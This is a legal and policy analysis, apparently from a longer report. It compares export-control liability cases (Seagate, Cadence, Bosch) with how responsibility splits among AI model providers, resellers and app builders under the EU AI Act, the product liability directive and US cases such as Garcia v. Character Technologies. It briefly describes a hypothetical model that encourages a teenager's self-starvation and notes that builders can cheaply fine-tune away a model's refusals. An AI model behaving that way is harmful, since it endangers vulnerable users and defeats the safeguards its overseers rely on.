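The rules also forbid causing or aiding a violation, so BIS can pursue people who never exported anything in their own name. In a case described by Visual Compliance (2018), BIS charged the company Trilogy with exporting controlled items to Russia without licences, and separately charged its president with causing, aiding or abetting those exports. Someone who runs a shell company can therefore be charged along with it.

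Carriers have objected to this rule more than anyone. In 2018, FedEx paid $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers ship goods to organisations on the Entity List. It then sued the Commerce Department, arguing that a company that carries millions of packages a day should not be liable for aiding a violation it didn't know about. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022. The court held only that the department had not clearly exceeded its powers. It did not hold that strict liability for helpers is the best reading of the law, but the rule still applies to carriers.

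A freight forwarder that files the export declaration is responsible for what it tells the government, even if a customer supplied the information. In some sales, the foreign buyer agrees in writing to take responsibility for licensing and appoints an American forwarder, which becomes the exporter for licensing purposes. The forwarder must then work out whether the pump needs a licence, and the maker must give it the technical information to do so. BIS can bar a forwarder from representing clients before it, in addition to any fine.

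Another rule, General Prohibition Ten, applies to anyone who knows that a violation involving an item has occurred or is about to occur. That person may not sell, transport, finance, forward or service the item, among other things. If the pump maker learns that its pumps are in the weapons laboratory, it can't send a technician to repair them, even if the original sale was innocent. A bank that learns the same thing can't keep financing the deal. The rule also forbids storing or using the item, so even an innocent owner may need BIS's permission to do anything with it.

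### When the reseller is abroad

The foreign distributor needs an American licence to re-export the pump wherever the maker would have needed one to send it there directly.

Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that a change of end user or end use within one foreign country can require a licence, even if the item stays where it is. Exyte, a German company, paid a $1.5 million penalty in January 2026 for unlicensed transfers inside China to a chipmaker on the Entity List, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*.

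American export controls can also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers some products with no American parts, if a factory made them using certain American technology or equipment based on such technology. A foreign company can therefore break American law even when its product and customer are also foreign.

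BIS can cut a small foreign trading company off from American goods by putting it on the Entity List or denying its export privileges, even when it can't collect a fine. This works much like a provider suspending an account, except that every other seller has to follow the restriction too.

### Brokers who never own the goods

Brokers arrange deals without buying, selling or handling the goods. An arms broker might connect a ministry that wants rifles with a factory in another country that makes them, and take a commission. Rules that apply only to exporters would not cover the broker.

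The United States closed this gap for weapons in 1996. Its arms rules define brokering as acting on someone else's behalf to facilitate a deal in defence goods or services, even if the goods are foreign and never pass through the country. The definition covers negotiating, arranging, financing and insuring a sale, as well as transport and freight forwarding. Brokers generally must register with the State Department, report their activities each year and get advance approval for the more sensitive deals. The rules apply to Americans wherever they are, to foreigners in the United States, and to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

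EU controls are narrower. A common position adopted in 2003 requires member states to control arms brokering on their territory, but only encourages them to control brokering by their citizens elsewhere. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers brokers who arrange sales between two countries outside the EU. These brokers need authorisation if the authorities tell them that listed items may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and they must tell the authorities if they already know this. The regulation doesn't count transport, finance or insurance as brokering.

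The American definition covers more of the people who make a deal possible, but it also regulates many who do routine work. The European definition excludes shippers and insurers, though other rules, such as an arms embargo or sanctions, may still apply to them. For model access, the nearest equivalent of a broker would be someone who introduces banned customers to a reseller for a fee and never handles their requests to the model.

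### The EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause

The EU generally doesn't claim authority over foreign distributors that resell European goods. It has tried to reach them through their suppliers' contracts instead. Since March 2024, EU companies that export certain sensitive goods, including aircraft parts, firearms and the electronics on the Common High Priority List, have had to forbid their buyers to re-export the goods to Russia. Exports to partner countries such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

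The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must tell its national authority if it learns of one. Under the European Commission's model clause, the buyer also promises to use its best efforts to stop resellers from defeating the ban and to monitor for such resale. If the buyer breaks the clause, the exporter can end the contract and claim a percentage of its value.

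This is a legally required flow-down clause, but it gets weaker at each step. A German pump maker that leaves the clause out breaks EU law. If its distributor in Kazakhstan sells to Russia despite the clause, the distributor has normally broken only a contract, which the maker would have to enforce against its own customer. The trading company that buys from the distributor has made no promise to the maker.

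There is little public evidence on whether the clause works. Contracts and breach reports are mostly confidential, and the timing makes trade figures hard to interpret. In December 2023, the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions for handling payments linked to Russia's military industry, and banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates became much more reluctant to process such payments. A later fall in suspicious trade could easily be due to the banks' reluctance rather than the clause. A better test would compare trade in goods the clause covers with trade in similar goods it doesn't cover, sold through the same countries.

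The EU seems to have thought the clause wasn't enough. In June 2024, it adopted a further requirement for exporters of high-priority goods to assess the risk of diversion and take steps to reduce it. This is my guess, because exporters don't have to publish how often they have enforced the clause.

### Seagate: a mistake about the law

In August 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made goods sold to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Two of the only three companies that could make hard disk drives quickly stopped selling to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, kept selling to it.

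BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* explains that Seagate misread the rule as covering only the last stage of manufacturing, when it covered the whole process. Seagate's factories used a laser inspection system and other equipment based on controlled American technology, so the drives needed a licence.

Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei and that its rivals had stopped doing so. In September 2020, its chief financial officer said publicly that he saw no particular restriction on selling to Huawei. In January 2021, an equipment supplier told Seagate in writing that products made with the supplier's machines could need a licence if they were going to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping, and between January and September it approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totalling more than $1 billion. By the time it stopped, it had supplied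 about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion.

BIS charged Seagate with 429 violations, all under the provision that requires no proof of intent. The Huawei rule did require knowledge that Huawei was a party to the deal, but Seagate's knowledge of that was never in doubt. Seagate's mistake about the law was no defence to a civil charge. It had maintained in 2022 that its drives were not subject to American rules, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

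Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million over five years and undergo audits. BIS also imposed a denial order, which would cut Seagate off from American exports, but suspended it for five years. BIS (2023) put the penalty at more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. If the fine was only slightly more than double the profit, a company that expected to be caught less than half the time could still have come out ahead on average. The threat of the denial order probably deters a hard-drive maker more than the fine does.

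### Cadence: facts that staff already had

Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. From 2015 to 2020, its Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans, worth $45.3 million, to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The name was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear weapons research.

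A check of the customer's name against the list would have found nothing, since BIS didn't add the alias until 2022. But many people at Cadence had seen signs of who the customer was. The address in the customer database didn't exist and closely resembled one on the university's campus. Staff addressed training invitations for the customer's employees to the university. A few months after the listing, one employee warned colleagues by email to be careful about which name they used, because the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed equipment on the campus, which one of them described as a military base.

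Some of the warnings reached managers outside China. In 2016, a vice president told a colleague that the customer designed chips for the Chinese supercomputer TianHe. In 2020, a credit manager noted that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Finance staff treated the lack of information as a question of whether the customer would pay. Cadence then made another $15.6 million in exports to the customer.

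Cadence's American lawyers noticed the connection in September 2020, after stepping up their checks, and stopped the sales. The company then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer", and transferred software and technology that it had already exported illegally. BIS charged this under General Prohibition Ten. A company that discovers an illegal sale therefore can't fix the problem by passing the goods to someone else.

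In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, according to the Department of Justice. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports a civil penalty of $95 million and a criminal fine of $118 million, with credits reducing the total to just over $140 million. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) points out that the civil charges were based on "reason to know". BIS therefore did not have to prove that any one person had put all the facts together. Otherwise, the obvious defence would have been that nobody had, because the company's sales, technical and finance teams each held only some of the facts.

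Cadence could also withhold the licence keys to its software, a safeguard that pump makers lack. Because of gaps in Cadence's systems, three other customers downloaded its software after BIS had listed them, but they couldn't unlock most of it because Cadence withheld the keys.

### What disclosure and compliance are worth

BIS wants companies to report their own violations and publishes how much doing so reduces the penalty. Its guidance sets a starting penalty, which other factors then raise or lower.

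| Type of case | Company disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. An official from the Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress that this is too low to deter violations, and compared it with the maximum of about $1.2 million under the arms export rules.

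A disclosure counts only if senior management authorises it and the company makes it before the government starts investigating the same facts. BIS can still refer a disclosed case to prosecutors. A good compliance programme can also reduce a penalty, particularly if the company found the problem through it. If a company finds a significant violation and deliberately does not disclose it, BIS holds that against the company.

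Between 2020 and 2024, for example, two subsidiaries of the German manufacturer Bosch sold Huawei $72 million worth of sensors and software that fell under the foreign direct product rule. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* that Bosch's American export compliance team had only two employees, and that staff overlooked several warnings from other companies, including one that mentioned Seagate's $300 million fine.

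Bosch reported itself while still investigating, and later added 66 compliance staff. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up its $11.4 million profit. BIS (2026) set a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the shipments. Each agency credited what Bosch paid the other, so Bosch paid about $36.2 million in all.

The discount for disclosure is harder to see when the cases are compared. Bosch disclosed its violations and paid 50% of the value of its sales, while Seagate didn't disclose and paid 27%. Cadence paid a civil penalty of about 210% of the value of its 56 sales and loans, before credits. The comparison between Bosch and Seagate isn't entirely fair, because BIS revised its penalty guidance in 2024, between the two settlements, and Seagate's sales were about 15 times larger than Bosch's. But a company deciding whether to disclose can't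 predict its fine very accurately.

A company may also consider its chances of being caught. For an ordinary $10 million violation, disclosure sets the starting penalty at up to $5 million, while hiding it risks up to $10 million, so hiding is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the concealment persuades BIS that the case is egregious, the risk rises to $20 million and the break-even chance falls to 25%. The possibility of prosecution lowers it further. Disclosure therefore makes most sense for companies that expect to be found out, such as those with many employees who know what happened.

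### Does a knowledge standard reward not looking?

If the law punishes companies for what they know, a cynical company might try to know as little as possible. The rule on deliberate avoidance is meant to prevent this, and it works fairly well against companies that suspect something. For example, a sales manager who tells staff not to ask about the laboratory's email address has created evidence of knowledge. Under its penalty guidance, BIS also considers whether a company arranged its business to shield itself from finding out.

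The rule is weaker against a company that never becomes suspicious, because it can't deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion it doesn't have. A tiny distributor that sells through an automated website, keeps few records and employs nobody who understands export rules may never become aware of a high probability that something is wrong with a sale. Cadence's staff, by contrast, left years of emails for investigators to read. The company would have been much harder to charge if they had never written their suspicions down.

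Strict liability covers part of this gap. If the goods needed a licence regardless of what the seller knew, the tiny distributor is liable anyway, and not checking only makes a costly accidental violation more likely. Bosch received a $36 million penalty despite its thin staffing. Being short-staffed may have helped it in the criminal case, though, since Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful.

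The objection is right about sales where liability depends on knowledge, but mostly wrong about the rest. The knowledge standard works best alongside specific duties, such as getting a licence, keeping records or registering as a broker. Nobody has to prove what a company knew to show that it failed to do one of these.

### What a usage policy lacks

A model provider's usage policy can copy much of the wording of these rules, but the provider lacks the state's power to enforce them. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy, but it couldn't fine the company or send anyone to prison. A provider could require an agreed payment for breaches in its contracts, as the EU's model clause does, but American and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the provider's interest. A suspended builder can also switch to another provider, as FoloToy seems to have done, because no provider has a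 duty to respect another's ban.

Export law can also impose duties on people who have signed no contract, such as the bank, the forwarder and the president of the shell company. By contrast, a provider's usage policy usually doesn't bind someone who advertises stolen API access or processes payments for an unauthorised reseller, though that person may be breaking other laws.

Export rules and flow-down clauses differ most when a product is resold. The pump from Ohio stays subject to American export rules however many companies buy it, even if their contracts don't mention the rules. A flow-down clause stops binding later buyers once one seller leaves it out of a contract.

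## Who is legally responsible when an application built on someone else's model causes harm?

In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what model providers and application builders must do, and a separate directive covers who must compensate people injured by a defective product. The United States has no comparable federal law on either subject. Victims there usually have to sue under state negligence and product liability law, which courts have only begun to apply to AI.

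### What a model provider owes a builder under the AI Act

The Act calls both companies "providers" but gives them different duties. OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a foundation model, while a company that sells a homework app under its own name is usually the provider of an AI system.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that intend to build on their models. The documentation must explain what the model can and can't do and enable builders to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the technical means of integrating it, the origin of its training data and the usage policy, so a provider that withholds its usage policy from builders breaks EU law.

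Article 53 doesn't require OpenAI to find out who uses the homework app, check what the app does or enforce the usage policy against it. The homework company receives information about the model but doesn't have to give OpenAI any in return.

Providers of open-weight models can be exempt from this documentation duty if they publish the weights and certain other information under a free licence. A builder that runs such a model on its own machines may therefore get the least guidance, even though only the builder can control what the model does there.

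The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the provider must assess and reduce these risks throughout the model's life, including after release. Some of these risks may appear only in products that other companies build, so this duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring oversight of applications.

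Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Signatories use a standard documentation form and promise to answer builders' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. For the most capable models, the code's example safeguards include filtering requests and answers, and limiting access to vetted users. The code doesn't require a provider to inspect every application.

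### When a builder takes on a provider's duties

A builder that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Very few builders will reach that threshold. Suppose the homework company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 marked essays of about 1,000 tokens each, or five million tokens in total. If the original model was trained on ten trillion tokens, one pass through the essays would take roughly one two-millionth of the computing power used for the original training. To reach the threshold of one third, the company would need more than three billion essays.

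Builders often don't know how much computing power the provider used to train the model. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For a model that took 10^27 operations to train, this substitute threshold is a hundred times lower than the real one, so a builder may take on legal duties it would have avoided if the provider had disclosed the figure.

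A builder that crosses the threshold mostly has to document its own changes and new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the builder must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it.

This test measures computing power rather than danger, so a builder that deliberately removed a model's refusals would probably stay far below the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that developers can undo a model's safety training cheaply, and that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and bases it on a broader test, whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission could therefore still pursue an extreme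 case, but the builder would have good reason not to expect it.

Responsibility is less clear when a builder fine-tunes a model through an API. The guidelines suggest that control over the model's weights may help decide whether the original provider or the builder made the modification. If OpenAI fine-tunes the model on its own computers and never hands over the weights, it may remain responsible for the result.

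A separate rule covers high-risk systems, which include some AI products used in education, employment and credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new high-risk purpose. For example, a private school would become the system's provider if it reconfigured the homework app to decide which applicants to admit.

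The homework company would then have to give the school technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. The company could avoid these duties by having clearly stated in its terms beforehand that nobody may turn its app into a high-risk system, whether or not it enforces that rule.

The company that supplies the underlying model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This applies to open-weight models too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these responsibilities in June.

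### Which duties apply now?

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The table combines the new dates with older ones that still matter.

| Date | What starts to apply | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and other duties for new general-purpose models | Model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; disclosure that a chatbot is an AI | Both |
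| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | Builders, and providers with their own apps |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before August 2025 | Model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as education and credit | Mostly builders |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products | Product makers |

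According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new bans also cover systems that weren't designed to make such material, if they foreseeably will and lack reasonable safeguards. The developer of an ordinary photo editor can therefore break the law by relying on an image model that refuses too few requests for this material.

High-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the rules unless someone substantially modifies them later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a company that sells exam-marking software an incentive to release it early and change it as little as possible.

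Supervision is also split. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office supervises model providers, as well as applications built by the developer of the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other applications. If the homework app ran on GPT, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the homework company. Neither would automatically see the whole problem, although builders can now report model providers to the AI Office through a dedicated channel.

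The AI Office can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or order it to withdraw a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). But a fine doesn't compensate anyone the application has harmed. The Commission proposed a directive to help victims sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

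### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it through the cloud. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. So if a talking toy for three-year-olds gave unsafe answers about matches, its maker couldn't rely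 on a warning in the manual not to ask about them.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. Much of the misuse that providers worry about therefore falls outside it. Someone who loses €5,000 to a scam email written with the homework app can't use the directive to recover the money, and a school can't use it to recover the cost of spending weeks investigating ghostwritten essays.

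National parliaments have to turn the directive into law before victims can rely on it against companies. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, while twelve other countries had draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim may have to rely on the old national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

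### A faulty app and a weak model

Suppose a small company sells an app that gives teenagers an AI friend. The company added a filter to detect talk of self-starvation and show a helpline, but an update broke it. The app runs on a model that its provider advertised as suitable for teenagers, but the model tends to go along with harmful plans in long conversations. A fifteen-year-old talks to the app for weeks about eating less. The model encourages her, no helpline appears, and she ends up in hospital. A court puts her losses at €200,000.

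She has a strong claim against the app's builder, because the app was for teenagers and lacked a working safeguard. The builder would probably be liable even if its filter had worked as designed and only the model had been defective, since a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product.

She could also sue the model provider as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the app defective. The directive mentions AI systems rather than models, but its definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work, which seems to cover a model behind an API. The provider might argue that the model only supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument looks fairly weak, because the recital's examples of information are media files and e-books, and the girl's complaint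 is about how the software behaved towards her.

The provider has a better defence if the builder caused the problem. A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product maker gave it. If the builder instructed the model to agree with everything the user suggested, the provider could blame the app's design. It is less certain whether instructions to the model count as instructions to the provider, and the courts haven't had a chance to decide.

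A usage policy that forbids apps for teenagers would be evidence that the provider never meant the model for them, but a court could still find that use foreseeable, particularly if the provider asked no questions at sign-up. The provider here had advertised the model for teenagers, so it couldn't argue that it never meant them to use it.

To prove her case, the girl would need to know what the model wrote. A court can order both companies to disclose relevant evidence. If they fail to comply, it must presume a defect, although they can try to rebut the presumption. But if the provider deleted its logs after 30 days, it can't disclose them, and the app's records may be the only copy. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

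If both companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so she can recover the full €200,000 from either company, but only once. Under national law, the company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other, which is called recourse.

A gateway between the model provider and the application developer might count as a distributor. It would then be liable mainly if the injured person couldn't identify a responsible company in the EU, asked the gateway to name one, and got no answer within a month. A gateway that knows which provider served a request should be able to avoid this liability fairly easily.

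### How an indemnity changes who pays

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses from certain claims. Under their commercial terms, large model providers have typically indemnified builders against copyright claims over the model's outputs, and builders have indemnified providers against claims arising from the builders' applications.

Suppose a court would assign 60% of the girl's losses to the builder and 40% to the provider. She recovers everything from the provider, which then tries to recover the 60% from the builder.

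| Situation | Girl receives | Provider finally pays | Builder finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, builder can pay | €200,000 | €80,000 | €120,000 |
| Builder indemnifies provider and can pay | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Builder has only €20,000, with or without indemnity | €200,000 | €180,000 | €20,000 |

The girl receives the same amount in every row because she never signed the contract between the companies. The directive also forbids contract terms that limit liability to an injured person, so the app's terms of service couldn't take away her claim.

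In the last row, the indemnity is worth nothing to the provider. Many builders are small, so a provider that relies on their promises to pay may have less protection than it has on paper. It can protect itself better by requiring builders to carry insurance, or by checking a risky product before a claim arises.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right of recourse against a small company that supplies it with a software component. This could protect a start-up that sells a safety filter to a toymaker, but it wouldn't help OpenAI, which is far too large, or a small builder that integrates OpenAI's model.

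### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known US case on this division of responsibility concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

Google didn't run the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised allegations that Character Technologies' founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. According to the allegations, they left to start their own company, which later used Google's cloud. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

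Garcia argued that Google was liable as the manufacturer of a component. American courts generally don't hold a supplier responsible just because someone else built a dangerous product with its part. The supplier can be liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration made the product defective.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claim continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided infrastructure essential to running it. Google denied this, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025). The judge also treated the app as a product for claims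 about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worried that the reasoning could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for the results. That reading seems too broad, because Garcia alleged an unusually close relationship between Google and Character AI. She said that Google had employed Character AI's founders, helped to create the technology and taken part in integrating it. A plaintiff would have a harder case against a model provider that only sold a toymaker API access, unless she could show that the model itself was defective.

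The ruling may still discourage providers from helping builders. If a provider's engineer spends a month improving a companion app's safeguards, the app becomes safer, but a future claimant can use that work as evidence of the provider's substantial participation.

The ruling resolved very little. The judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and she decided only that they could support a claim if proved. Google could still have contested the facts and the law, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective component.

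### Later lawsuits and state laws

Many later lawsuits don't raise the question of how to divide responsibility. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Their 16-year-old son had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide. OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot, so there was no separate builder who might share responsibility.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applications for other companies, alleging that it discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him proceed directly against Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether the allegations were true, but it suggests that a supplier takes on more legal risk when it makes decisions for its customers than when it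 only sells them a tool.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 regulates companion chatbots and puts its duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. The operator must, among other things, have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. People injured by a violation can sue. For a companion app built on Claude, the operator would normally be the app's developer rather than Anthropic.

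The other law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault, so a provider and a builder can still blame each other.

### Should regulators start with the model provider?

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered this question for developers who fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. They did not cover companies that use a model unmodified, so their argument applies only partly to applications built that way.

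Governments could directly regulate developers who modify someone else's model, require the original model provider to reduce the risks from modifications, or pass no new regulation and rely on guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness.

They would start with model providers mainly for practical reasons. There are fewer providers than customers, and providers generally have more money and expertise. Many already monitor customers and restrict fine-tuning. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A regulator would struggle to supervise them all, and the paperwork would burden the smallest organisations most.

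Williams and colleagues also acknowledge problems with this approach. A regulator that can act only against the provider may be unable to stop a builder that removes safeguards. A provider could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself. It might also store far more user conversations to prove that it was monitoring use, or ban useful modifications altogether. Few of these measures work once a provider has published its model's weights.

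They see tort law as a useful supplement because it can deal with harms lawmakers didn't foresee and imposes costs only when harm has happened. But tort law develops slowly, and a victim may know too little about the model to prove that either company was careless. Voluntary guidance would be quicker. A small builder could cite it when asking a provider for safety information, and a court could use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

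The paper recommends guidance for model providers and the developers who modify their models, regulation of providers, and closer study of harm from modified models before governments regulate those developers. If such regulation proves necessary, developers who knowingly weaken safeguards, or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk, would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

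This seems a better test than the EU's one-third threshold. It would cover a company that used a few thousand examples to remove a model's refusals, which the EU's threshold would almost certainly miss. But it would be harder to apply, since a regulator would have to find out what the company knew. The case for new duties is still somewhat speculative because, as Williams and colleagues admit, verified examples of harm from modified models are scarce.

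### Does monitoring make a provider more liable?

A provider's lawyers might worry that every classifier flag is evidence that the company knew about a problem, in which case the safest course would be not to monitor for misuse. Export law discourages this by treating deliberate avoidance as a form of knowledge, but injury law works differently, and the importance of what the provider knew depends on the claim.

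| Type of claim | Does the provider's own knowledge matter? |
|---|---|
| EU product liability | Very little |
| Negligence | Yes, but so does what it should have known |
| Aiding and abetting another company's wrongdoing | Yes, usually decisively |

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. If outside researchers had shown that long conversations weakened the companion app's model, the provider couldn't defend itself by proving that it never tested for this. Monitoring would have given it a chance to fix the problem.

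In a negligence case, a warning that the provider ignored is damaging evidence. But a provider that sells a model for teenagers' apps and never checks how it behaves in them may also be careless, because the risk is foreseeable. For models with systemic risk, the AI Act already requires providers to track and report serious incidents, so choosing not to monitor for them could be illegal.

The worry is strongest for aiding and abetting, which usually requires actual knowledge. In Garcia, the judge allowed such a claim against Google partly because its employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. She found it plausible to infer that Google knew the later app was defective. Goldman points out that she couldn't yet consider any steps Google or Character.AI had taken to address the concern, which might have defeated the inference.

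That evidence came from employees discussing a model before release, not from monitoring customers. A provider could avoid creating such evidence only by stopping its staff from discussing safety at all, which would be absurd and would make any dangerous model much harder to fix.

Monitoring creates a legal risk if a provider collects more warnings than it can handle. In the earlier gateway example, only 95 of the 595 people flagged were abusers. If one of the 95 later hurt someone, the victim's lawyer would present the flag as a warning that the provider ignored. The provider could answer that most flags were wrong, but its defense would be much stronger if someone had reviewed the account and recorded why the company did or didn't act.

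## Which duties should fall on the provider, the intermediary and the application builder?

Existing law settles only part of this question. European law requires OpenAI to give the homework company documentation about its model, for example, but it doesn't require either company to check whether the app has started selling ghostwritten essays. People who want to fill such gaps disagree about which company should take on most of the duties.

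### Gatekeepers, builders and shared duties

Some people want the model provider to act as gatekeeper. Williams and colleagues lean toward this for modified models, mainly because providers are few and have the most money and expertise. Brown reaches a similar conclusion about models accessed through an API. Only the provider can change the model, and the API lets it prohibit uses and monitor for them, so a regulator could make the provider primarily responsible for finding and fixing risks.

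Brown also cites a 1916 New York case in which the court held that Buick should have tested the parts of its cars before selling them, since neither the buyer nor the dealer knew much about how they were made. The case is weaker support for gatekeeping than it seems, because Buick had bought the defective wheel from a supplier, which put it closer to the homework company's position in the chain than to OpenAI's. But Buick could easily test a wheel, whereas a company with a dozen employees can't test a foundation model nearly as well.

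Others would put most duties on the builder, because it knows what the product is for. The British government took roughly this approach in 2023, when it planned to rely on each sector's existing regulators and to focus on companies that supply products containing AI. A medical regulator knows what makes a diagnostic tool safe, and the tool's developer knows which patients it is for, but the model provider may know neither.

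The third option is to divide the duties according to what each company knows and can do. In an open letter that Brown quotes, European civil society groups argued that putting every duty on downstream companies would make AI less safe, because those companies often can't change the model. But the groups also thought downstream companies were best placed to arrange human oversight and test a system for its particular use.

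I think the duties should be divided, because the provider and the builder often each hold half of the relevant facts. But each company may then expect another to act. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but thought someone else, usually elsewhere in the chain, should deal with them. Each task within a shared duty therefore needs a named company responsible for it.

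### How three sets of guidance divide the work

The American government's most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its recommendations are voluntary, and the latest version is a second draft from January 2025. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

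The draft assigns most duties to the model's original developer, which knows the most about the model and controls how others first get access. The developer should test the model, add safeguards in proportion to the risk, and delay or limit a release if the safeguards aren't good enough. After release, it should monitor its API for misuse and ask its distribution channels to do the same and share what they learn. Application builders should start from the developer's information and manage the risks of their own products. App stores should set terms that reduce misuse and should collect evidence of violations.

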